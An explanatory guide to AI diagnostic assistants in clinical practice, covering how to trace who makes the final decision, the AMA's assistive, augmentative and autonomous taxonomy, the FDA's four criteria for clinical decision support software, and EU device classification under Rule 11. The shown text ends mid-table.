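# AI diagnostic assistants in clinical practice: which uses keep a clinician as the final decision-maker

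## How AI is used in diagnosis, and how to tell who decides

Diagnostic AI is software that turns information about a patient, such as a scan, a blood result or a conversation in a consulting room, into output relevant to diagnosis. The output may be a draft note, a list of possible diseases, an alarm, a reordered queue of scans or a finished report. In most uses, a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional) makes the final decision. In a few, the software closes some cases without a clinician looking at them.

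It can be hard to tell from the test itself who makes the final decision. Clinics photograph the retina to look for eye damage from diabetes, and the photograph is the same whether a person or software reads it. US billing codes separate three versions of the service, all listed in the insurer Anthem's coverage policy, *Clinical UM Guideline*. Under code 92227, clinical staff review the picture remotely. Under 92228, a physician or other qualified professional interprets it. Under 92229, software analyses it on the spot and issues the report. Each code has a different final decision-maker, the person or system whose judgment determines what happens to the patient, with no later check before it takes effect.

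### The uses

Some uses begin before anyone has a diagnosis in mind. An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppose a 61-year-old man sees his family doctor about a sore knee and mentions, on his way out, that climbing stairs now leaves him short of breath. The draft covers the knee but leaves out the breathlessness. If the doctor signs it without adding the symptom, the next clinician who reads the note won't see a possible sign of early heart failure.

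Data extraction software searches years of a patient's letters, reports and laboratory values and pulls out the items a clinician needs. For example, a woman comes to a lung clinic with a cough, and her file contains a four-year-old radiology report that advised a repeat scan of a small nodule. If the software's summary omits that report, it still looks complete, so the specialist has no reason to search the file.

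Other software uses a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to list possible diseases, often in order of likelihood. For example, a doctor enters the findings of a patient with fatigue, weight loss and low blood sodium. The software lists adrenal insufficiency, a rare hormone deficiency, third, after depression and thyroid disease. The doctor had not considered it and now has to decide whether to test for it. Such tools are a form of clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations.

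Alerts are decision support that clinicians receive without asking for it. On a surgical ward, software recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whenever a nurse records new observations. Two days after a bowel operation, one man's score passes the threshold and the software sends a message to the nurse's phone. The man in the next bed has the same infection, but the software sends no message because his score stays just below the threshold.

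In imaging, the names of the software types begin with CAD, for "computer-aided". Triage software (CADt) notifies a clinician of a suspicious scan or moves it up the reading list. For example, a head scan with a probable bleed goes from fourteenth place to first, and the radiologist opens it within minutes. Detection software (CADe) marks possible findings. Diagnosis software (CADx) also characterises them, for instance by rating how suspicious a lump on a mammogram looks. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, writes that the older detection tools produced too many false positives, and that almost all modern breast AI is CADx, used alongside a radiologist who reads the image anyway.

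A newer kind of product reads the image and drafts the radiologist's report. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two for chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both received a "breakthrough" designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2026, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. For example, if a patient with a fever has an X-ray, the software might write "no consolidation", and the radiologist then edits or accepts the sentence.

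Many breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two clinicians read each image and a rule settles any disagreement. An AI can replace one of the clinicians as the second reader. It is an independent reader if it produces its reading without access to the clinician's. For example, a radiologist might pass a woman's mammogram as normal while the AI flags a patch of calcification. Under the programme's rule, another radiologist then reviews the mammogram and decides whether to call her back.

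In the last group of uses, software reports results without a clinician. Under code 92229, a patient with diabetes can have his retina photographed at his family doctor's office and leave with a result that no eye specialist has seen. In breast screening, the company Vara says its own product holds the first European certification for reporting a mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. In this method, called autonomous triage, the AI reports the cases it classes as clearly normal and sends all others to a clinician. Vara also says that screening programmes will not adopt the method immediately.

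### How often a flag is right

Two measures describe how well a test separates the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Neither gives the clinician what she most wants to know when a flag appears, which is how likely this patient is to have the disease. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends on how common the condition is in the group under test:

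PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, given to 10,000 people of whom 1% have the disease, would flag 90 of the 100 sick people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value (PPV) would be 90 ÷ 1,080, or about 8%, so 11 of every 12 flags would be false. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same test would have a PPV of about 69%. A PPV that a vendor measured in another population may therefore be far off for a hospital's own patients, even if the software's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

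The patients without a flag matter too. In the screening example there are 8,920 of them, and 10 have the disease.

Most diagnostic AI produces a score, and the software flags a case when its score is above a threshold that someone has chosen, called the operating point. If a lower threshold raised the invented test's sensitivity to 95% and cut its specificity to 80%, the test would miss 5 sick people instead of 10, but it would flag 2,075 cases instead of 1,080. Whoever sets the operating point therefore makes part of the decision for every later patient, usually long before a clinician meets them.

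All these figures depend on someone first establishing who is sick. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses plasma cells in bone marrow smears, whose share of the marrow helps to diagnose the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells, so a high score shows only that the software agrees with one group of experts on one set of samples. Plasma cells may also make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a smear, so software can reach a high overall accuracy by labelling the other cells correctly while missing many of the plasma cells that the diagnosis depends on. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor basis for approval.

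Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came. This distinction matters because a clinician's presence protects against false alarms and missed cases in different ways, and often to different degrees. The FDA also says the bias grows when action is urgent, because the user has too little time to weigh other information.

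### Assistive, augmentative, autonomous

The American Medical Association (AMA) sorts AI services into three classes, and its terms for them are now used well beyond billing, their original purpose. They come from Appendix S of Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set that US insurers use to track and pay for medical services. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains that an AMA workgroup wrote the taxonomy so that billing codes would separate the machine's work from the physician's and lead to the right payment. The taxonomy was not designed as a test of safety. The paper's authors include people affiliated with an insurer and with device makers.

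The current version of the AMA's classification has applied since 2022. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) defines three classes of software and gives an example of each. Assistive software detects clinically relevant data without analysing it, as with an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Augmentative software analyses or quantifies data to give a clinically meaningful output, such as an estimate of blood flow through the coronary arteries. A physician or other qualified professional must interpret and report the results of both. Autonomous software, for which the example is retinal code 92229, interprets the data and reaches conclusions without concurrent physician involvement, and no physician report is necessary.

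In May 2026 the CPT Editorial Panel accepted a revision to its AI taxonomy. The revision takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*. The panel had classified 43 codes by the time it accepted the revision. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that applicants were unsure where "assistive" ended and "augmentative" began, and that physicians wanted to know when software output could stand without their interpretation.

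The new text turns on the "derived parameter", a number or category such as an index, score or classification. Under the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, assistive software supplies relevant data without deriving a parameter. Augmentative software derives one that differs in kind from the input, so that adding, averaging or measuring is not enough. Its makers should validate it against a metric already in clinical use or, if it is new, for its effect on patient management. Autonomous software derives the parameter and also interprets it. That class has three levels:

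- Level I: the software recommends a diagnosis or an action, and a physician must use judgment to implement or reject it.
- Level II: the software is about to act, and the physician has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for example through an alert.
- Level III: the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician intervenes.

The AMA does not define "AI" because it considers the term neither sufficient nor necessary to describe what a product does in the clinic. Products can be sorted without a definition, since the classes depend on outputs, but applicants must consult the appendix for "AI-enabled" services and have no rule for telling whether theirs is one. The line between assistive and augmentative is also blurred, because phrases like "risk for" appear among the assistive outputs and "risk scores" among the augmentative ones. It is also unclear how long a "reasonable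 opportunity" lasts at Level II.

The word "autonomous" is the most confusing term for working out who decides, because a Level I product is autonomous but still needs a physician's judgment. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the workgroup, told the AMA that autonomous devices remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026), on the consultant's blog Discoveries in Health Policy, reports that the revised table puts the retinal code 92229 at Level I, but chatbots wrote the commentary, so it deserves some caution. If that is right, the physician's judgment is a real check on one of the retinal test's two results but may not be on the other. "Refer to an eye specialist" needs somebody to make the referral, whereas "No disease found, repeat in a year" takes effect unless someone objects.

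Labels can also understate the role of triage software. *Valuing diagnostic AI*, a 2025 proposal for billing codes modelled on the AMA's classes, counts a "preliminary filter or triage tool" as assistive, the class with the least machine involvement. Yet software that reorders a reading list acts before any physician sees the scan. The FDA has suggested its own scheme for generative AI, which FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* describes as combining how far the software acts unaided with the harm a wrong output could do. None of these labels can replace examining the workflow in which the product will be used.

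### Following each output to the patient

A buyer or clinical lead can find the final decision-maker by following every possible output from the AI until it reaches the patient. They can do this on paper in an afternoon, with someone from the department present.

1. List everything the software can put out. Include the positive result, the negative result, the uncertain one, the error message ("image quality too poor"), the late result and no output at all.
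2. For each, write down what happens next if nobody does anything unusual. Who receives it, on which screen, and what is the default if that person is busy?
3. Find the last moment at which a clinician could change the course before the patient feels the effect. Write down what that clinician has in front of them and how long they have.
4. If there is such a moment, the clinician may be the final decision-maker for that output. If there is none, the software is, or whoever set its operating point.
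5. Estimate how many patients will follow each path in a year and how many of them will have the disease.

When people work out who makes a decision, they most often overlook the cases where the software gives no output. On a surgical ward, a sepsis alert brings a nurse to the bedside, and the nurse calls a doctor. A patient who triggers no alert stays on the ordinary schedule of observations, with the next one perhaps four hours away. Nobody has decided that he does not have sepsis. He would be on the same schedule if the ward had no software, so the missing alert makes no difference as long as staff watch him as closely as they did before it was installed. But once nurses expect a message whenever a patient deteriorates, they start to take the absence of one as a sign that the patient is well. This is the omission form of automation bias.

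Software that reorders a reading list is a clearer case, because it can make an unflagged patient worse off even if everyone stays just as careful. Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan, and the fourth scan in the list shows a bleed that the AI has missed. The radiologist will reach it in 30 minutes. If the AI moves five scans from behind it to the front, the wait becomes 80 minutes, whether or not those five flags are correct. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes every diagnosis, but the software determines how long the patient waits, which is part of the treatment in a stroke unit.

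### Four questions

After writing down the paths, a reader can use four questions to tell whether a clinician makes a decision in them. Three draw on the US statute on decision support, as the FDA interprets it, and European law is relevant to two of the questions.

If some cases never reach a clinician before the result takes effect, the AI is the final decision-maker for those patients. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts decision support software from device regulation only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that it makes its recommendations to a health care professional. In Europe, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Vara interprets this as a duty to supervise the system continuously and return to full human reading when its performance drifts, not to have a person review each mammogram. Letting some cases bypass a clinician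 therefore does not by itself make a use unlawful.

*Does the clinician see the underlying evidence?* Another of the four conditions is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. This means seeing the image itself when the recommendation is based on an image, and the source document when it is based on an extracted fact. A coloured overlay on the scan is a weaker substitute because, as Gitau argues, knowing which areas a model relied on doesn't establish how far to trust it.

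The FDA considers whether the clinician has time to check the software's recommendation, a test that is not in the statute's wording. It treats software for critical, time-sensitive tasks as failing the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review.

One test of who decides is whether the clinician can disagree with the software in practice. The FDA interprets "recommendation" in the statute to exclude software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgment. The oversight duty in Article 14 also supports this test, because a person who cannot depart from the software's output has little oversight of it. Whether a clinician can disagree depends on how many clicks an override takes, whether they must justify overriding but not agreeing, and whether a hospital protocol already starts treatment when the flag appears.

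The table gives the answers for the usual form of each use. Local arrangements can change any of them.

| Use | Every case reaches a clinician first? | Sees the evidence? | Time to check? | Can disagree in practice? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note drafting | Yes, if the note needs a signature before it enters the record | Yes, the clinician was in the room | Usually, though memory fades by the end of a clinic | Yes, by editing | Clinician |
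| Data extraction | Yes for what the tool finds, no for what it misses | Only if each item links to its source | Depends on the length of the record | Yes, with the source open | Clinician, on evidence the software selected |
| Diagnostic suggestions | Yes | The patient's findings, yes; the reasons for the ranking, only if displayed | Usually, outside emergencies | Yes | Clinician |
| Alert that fires | Yes | At the bedside, and in the alert if it lists the values | Little | Yes, unless a protocol starts treatment | Clinician, under pressure |
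| Alert that does not fire | No | Nothing to see | Nothing prompts a check | Only if staff notice the patient unaided | No one; ordinary observation is the only safeguard |
| Scan triage | Yes for the diagnosis, no for the order | Yes, once the scan is open | Not before the delay | On the diagnosis, yes; on the order, only if someone watches the list | Clinician for the diagnosis, AI for the wait |
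| CADe or CADx alongside a clinician | Yes | Yes, the whole image | Depends on the reading pace | Yes | Clinician |
| AI as second reader | Yes, at least one | Yes | Depends on the reading pace | Depends on the rule for disagreement | Clinicians, under that rule |
| Reporting with no clinician | No for the cases the AI closes | No | No | Only afterwards | AI for those cases, a clinician for the rest |

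A signature is enough to answer only the first question. For example, a screening service might require a radiologist's name on every report. The AI marks a batch of mammograms as normal, and the radiologist confirms them from a list at 240 an hour, or 15 seconds each, without seeing the images unless she opens them. Every case reaches her and she signs every report, but she decides almost nothing, so this use belongs in the bottom row of the table.

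Records of how often clinicians overrule the software can expose such an arrangement, but only for some outputs. If a tool's PPV is 8%, clinicians who check carefully will dismiss about 92 of every 100 flags, so a log that shows them accepting nearly all is a clear warning. The log is much less useful for results that the AI marks as normal. In the screening example above, only about one unflagged patient in 890 had the disease, so a radiologist who checks carefully and one who just clicks through would leave almost identical records. To tell them apart, a hospital has to measure the time spent on each case or put known cancers among the cases marked normal.

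Gitau argues that pathologists who nominally remain in the loop may become a weaker check on the software each year. As it takes over routine smears, they see less of the full range of cells and may lose the skill to spot its errors. He gives no measurements of this effect. If he is right, a department that answered all four questions well when it installed a system cannot assume that the answers still hold some years later.

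## Which uses US law treats as medical devices

US law exempts diagnostic software from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that the clinician can review the output, but who makes the final decision is not a criterion. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is a device because it analyses an image, even when a radiologist checks every mark. A program that lists possible diagnoses from typed symptoms may fall outside device law, even if a hurried doctor accepts the first item without thinking.

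The difference matters to a buyer because it determines whether a regulator has examined the product. Makers of most diagnostic devices must submit evidence to the FDA before sale, and the FDA judges it against the product's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients the manufacturer states. The FDA does not review software outside the device definition before sale, so a hospital may be the first outside party to look at the evidence for it.

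The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA calls software that meets all four criteria "non-device CDS" (clinical decision support). The agency explains how it applies the criteria in its decision support guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance is not binding, and the criteria have not changed. The FDA applies them to each function of a product separately, so a hospital's record system can contain a sepsis alarm that is a device and a blood test reminder that is not.

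### The four criteria

Under criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body. Pathology slides and photographs of skin count as medical images. So does a picture taken for another reason, once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

A pattern is a series of repeated measurements, such as a heart tracing or the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. A single laboratory glucose result is not a pattern, and vital signs recorded at separate visits generally aren't either. The FDA accepts that these cases lie on a continuum. In one of its examples, software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the patient's record is a device because those readings form a pattern. In another, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily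 blood chemistry results and lists several options for intravenous fluids can be non-device CDS. A hospital considering a deterioration tool therefore needs to know how often it receives each measurement.

Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyse or print medical information, which includes symptoms, certain test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines. A radiologist's report is medical information, but the scan it describes is not. Software may therefore use a statement such as "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present", which reports a suspicious finding on a standard breast imaging scale. Well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance to the patient's care. Genetic variants with no established link to the diagnosis do not meet this requirement.

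Under criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA interprets "professional" broadly to include nurses, pharmacists and technologists, but software that advises patients or their carers does not meet the criterion. The output can be a list of options, ranked or unranked, or a list of possible next steps. It cannot be a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, because the FDA considers that this replaces or directs the professional's judgment.

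Criterion 4, the independent review described earlier, is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program uses a woman's record, including her latest mammography report, to list follow-up options after her annual mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to check the program's suggestions. The program is still a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, give details on whether the development and validation cases were independent, or show which variables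 led to the recommendation. By contrast, a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease can fall outside the device definition if it names the practice guideline it follows and shows how the patient's data match each of the guideline's criteria.

The criterion does not rule out large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. At a public town hall on 11 March, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said such software may qualify if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A fluent explanation beside each suggestion would cover only part of what the FDA recommends, because the clinician also needs information about the data and the validation results.

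### When only one recommendation is appropriate

A program that names the only suitable antibiotic fails Criterion 3, although one that lists three antibiotics can pass. In January 2026 the FDA addressed this awkward result through enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce device requirements on a product that may be a device. The policy covers software that gives a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion.

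The FDA gives examples of software that offers a single option because only one is appropriate, but it gives no general test for when that is the case. In one example, a program assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. These patients as a group have two pathways, so the FDA apparently asks whether only one is appropriate for the individual. For software that suggests diagnoses, the FDA accepts a single answer when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Deoras also said that the policy covers a single risk score if one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

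A product under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, and the FDA could withdraw the policy without a new statute. A vendor who says that a product "does not need FDA clearance" may mean that it is not a device, or that it is a device but the FDA has chosen not to act against it. The FDA has not cleared the product in either case, so the buyer should ask which the vendor means and which criteria the vendor believes the product meets.

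### Time pressure still counts

The FDA kept time pressure and automation bias in its analysis when it revised the guidance in January, although some law-firm notes say it dropped them. It removed time-critical decisions from its interpretation of criterion 3, which is the only deletion listed in the revision history. Under criterion 4, it still treats software for a critical, time-sensitive task as failing. It also considers how automated the software is, and gives automation bias as the reason for considering both factors.

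The placement matters because enforcement discretion applies only when software fails criterion 3 and meets the others. An urgent alarm that gives one clearly appropriate instruction doesn't qualify because it also fails criterion 4. Software that works from text rather than images can also be a device. In another FDA example, the device combines a radiologist's written findings on a suspected stroke with other information from admission and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre.

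However, the FDA does not treat every tool in an emergency department or intensive care unit as a device. At the town hall, Deoras said that an acute care setting does not by itself determine whether a tool is a device, and that an alert may be non-device CDS if the professional has time to consider its basis. The guidance lists drug interaction warnings among its non-device examples.

### How the criteria separate similar products

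The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of products with nearly the same function. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the slides for the town hall, gives the criterion that each regulated version fails. The table uses the pairs from the slides, except that it compares the differential diagnosis tool with the sepsis alarm, which the FDA discusses separately.

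| Under enforcement discretion | Device under FDA oversight | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis based on guidelines | Also analyses the image to produce the findings or make measurements | 1: analyses an image |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4: too little time to review |
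| Gives a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Detects sepsis or stroke and sounds an alarm | 4: too little time to review |
| Recommends a pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after trauma | 4: too little time to review |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | 4: too little time to review |
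| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1: analyses a signal |

In both radiology examples, a clinician edits and finalises the report. If the software summarises findings that a radiologist has already written from the scan, someone can compare the summary with that human reading. When the software produces the findings from the image, there may be no human reading to compare them with, and the FDA keeps the product under its oversight. The chest X-ray drafting tools described earlier analyse the image, so the FDA regulates them too.

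The 24-hour figure in the cardiovascular pair is not a fixed cut-off. Deoras explained that the software fails criterion 4 because the clinician has too little time to consider the basis of the recommendation, and that some software predicting harm within 24 hours may still pass. So a developer cannot escape regulation just by changing the prediction window to 25 hours if clinicians still have to act at once.

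The differential diagnosis tool and the sepsis alarm may use the same symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The FDA says the alarm fails criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and criterion 4 because it supports an urgent decision. Enforcement discretion could excuse the first failure, so whether the alarm is regulated as a device depends on criterion 4. The differential diagnosis tool is under enforcement discretion because it sometimes presents a single diagnosis. A version that always presented a list of options could be non-device CDS if the clinician could review the basis for the list.

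The same reasoning helps classify ambient scribes and software that summarises records. The Cures Act has separate exemptions for electronic patient records and administrative support, and the FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among its examples of non-device decision support. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), clinical documentation may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction even when the software carries out several steps by itself. But if a scribe begins to suggest diagnoses, that function is decision support and must meet the four criteria to qualify as non-device software. A scribe that analysed the sound of a patient's voice for signs of depression would probably be a device. Deoras said such software would likely fail criteria 1 and 2.

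### Image software and the clinician's role

All software that analyses medical images fails criterion 1, so US law treats it as a medical device even if its output, such as a ranked list of possible diagnoses, would satisfy criterion 3. The FDA has separate regulations for the main types, and each regulation describes the device. In four of the five descriptions below, a clinician takes part in reading the image.

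| Regulation | Type | What the software does | Clinician's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 892.2070 | CADe | Marks parts of a radiology image that may be abnormal | Interprets the image; the software must not replace a radiologist's review, triage cases or recommend a diagnosis |
| 21 CFR 892.2060 | CADx for suspected cancer | Characterises lesions on the image | Makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment |
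| 21 CFR 892.2090 | CADe and CADx combined | Finds, locates and characterises fractures, lesions or other findings | Makes a complete review and the main decisions, which the software's analysis informs |
| 21 CFR 892.2080 | CADt | Notifies clinicians of time-sensitive images and helps to set priorities | Reads every case; the software must not remove any from the queue or point to a location on the image |
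| 21 CFR 886.1100 | Retinal diagnostic software | Evaluates eye images to screen for retinal disease | None in reading the image; the software is available only on prescription |

All five types are in Class II, the FDA's moderate-risk class. To sell a Class II device, the maker usually submits a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. The FDA has received a petition to exempt some of these types from premarket notification. An exempt product can go on sale without the FDA first reviewing its evidence, so a buyer should look up the clearance of the exact product and version instead of inferring it from the type.

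The descriptions also limit what a hospital can assume about a product's clearance. A CADt product leaves the normal reading process in place for every scan. A hospital that stopped reading the unflagged scans would be using the software outside that description, and the evidence behind the clearance would not cover that use. None of the four radiology types covers software that reports a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it, so a vendor offering that use in the United States would need to show an authorisation that covers it.

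The role a regulation gives the clinician is only part of how the maker intends people to use the software. A radiologist who confirms 240 mammograms an hour without opening them could be using a product whose regulation leaves every decision to her.

### A cleared insulin app and the count of AI devices

Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US health department, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet that used generative AI. Her statement about generative AI conflicts with a claim by UpDoc, whose diabetes app lets patients talk to software about their insulin. According to McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company describes as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

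FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator cleared on 23 December 2025 under number K253281. According to the FDA decision summary, the software gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a treatment plan from their health care provider. Because these instructions go to patients, the software could not have met criterion 3. The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make changes consistent with that plan without a new notification.

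The FDA's records offer less support for the claim about language models. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, published by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, notes that the decision summary names a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a separate "Clinical Service". Clinicians set the dosing instructions, algorithms, glucose targets and safety protocols, and the software computes insulin instructions from those settings. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the dosing logic as a fixed algorithm that always gives the same dose for the same inputs, and says that the language model handles the conversation.

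If that account is right, the spokesperson may not have counted a language model that only handles conversation as a generative AI device, but she did not explain how the FDA classifies UpDoc. Either way, the clearance is weak evidence that the FDA would accept a language model's own medical judgment. It also shows how approving a plan differs from approving each result, since the doctor sets the rules in advance and the patient may then change a dose without the doctor seeing the calculation. The algorithm makes the final decision on that dose, within the doctor's limits.

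### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. These devices are hard to test because users can type almost anything, the same question can produce different answers, and the company that supplies the underlying model may change it. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose policy changes, so a vendor cannot claim that its product "complies" with the paper. The FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

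The risk scheme mentioned earlier has two axes: activity and the consequence of relying on a wrong output. FDA Law Blog lists four levels of activity: providing information that does not direct action, providing information that does, acting under a health care professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The consequences range from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the scale. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high, as is advice on adjusting long-acting insulin, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than autonomously starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, because an error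 with the antibiotics could cause less harm.

The boundary between informing and directing is gradual. Hall Render explains that an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A chatbot might start by explaining the causes of chest pain and, ten messages later, tell the user that his own pain can wait until Monday. The FDA is considering how to assess conversations that shift like this. It is also asking whether risk rises when the user is a patient or a generalist, who may be less able than a specialist to judge an answer. Software that sends too many people to hospital can also cause harm, through unnecessary care and anxiety.

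These ideas overlap with the decision support criteria, but the two schemes would not always give the same answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA links its question about a user's ability to evaluate an output to criterion 4, and that the FDA's paper leaves existing decision support policy unchanged. But severity of harm, the paper's second axis, is not one of the four criteria. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist can be non-device CDS because the oncologist has time to review the studies behind the ranking, even though a wrong choice could cause severe harm.

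Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say which generative functions are devices, how much evidence it would expect at each point on the two axes, or how the axes relate to its existing Classes I to III. Formal policy may also take a long time. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its key guidance followed years later.

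The FDA's approach to evidence before sale draws on how doctors train and qualify. The maker would first run the finished product through standard tests of clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results under realistic conditions. The options range from past patient data, through silent testing (running the software on live cases while hiding its output from those who give care), to a prospective clinical study, which not every product would need.

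The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with such submissions and says it has lobbied for the change, argues for this exchange because a study before launch tests one version in one population, while monitoring can catch later failures. FDA Law Blog expects less to come of it because the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to use it. Under this approach, part of the testing would take place after hospitals' own patients are already exposed to the software. The FDA has asked how manufacturers, clinicians and institutions should divide the monitoring.

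### State laws that depend on clinician review

States regulate the clinics and professionals that use AI, whose duties can change when a clinician reviews the output. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and explain how to contact a human. A letter or email needs the notice at the beginning, and an online chat must display it throughout. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

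The California duty does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. If a clinic uses AI to draft explanations of biopsy results and a nurse reads each draft before it goes out, the clinic can send it without the notice. If the system sends the drafts automatically and a doctor samples ten a week, every message that nobody read in advance needs the notice. A clinic that relies on this exception should keep a record of who reviewed each message.

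Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates and to tell patients about its use. An automatic workflow without that review could therefore be lawful in California, if it includes a notice, but unlawful in Texas. Legislatures amend these laws often, so a health system that works in several states should check the current text in each before settling on one workflow.

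## Which rules apply in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease in individual patients. European law has no counterpart to the four US criteria, so software that only informs a clinician is usually still a device, even if the clinician can check its output.

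Software that warns about drug interactions can fall outside device regulation in the US, but in 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Snitem case that software is a device when it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. The Court was applying an older directive, but the current Regulation keeps the test of intended purpose and adds prediction and prognosis to the list of medical purposes. Software that only stores, sends or retrieves records is still not regulated as a device.

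### How Rule 11 sets the class

The EU sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Under Rule 11 of the Regulation, software that provides information clinicians use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

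Under another branch of Rule 11, software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if changes in vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, reads this branch as covering only software meant purely for monitoring, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations*. A sepsis alarm prompts decisions about treatment, so it falls under the main branch. Software that fits neither branch is in Class I.

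Read literally, Rule 11 would put most diagnostic software in Class III, because a wrong decision about almost any serious disease can kill. The group's guidance, which is not legally binding, softens this. As RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* explains, it combines the patient's condition with how much the information matters to the decision:

| Role of the software's information | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
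|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the diagnosis or determines treatment | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives care, for example by triage or as an aid to diagnosis | IIb | IIa | IIa |
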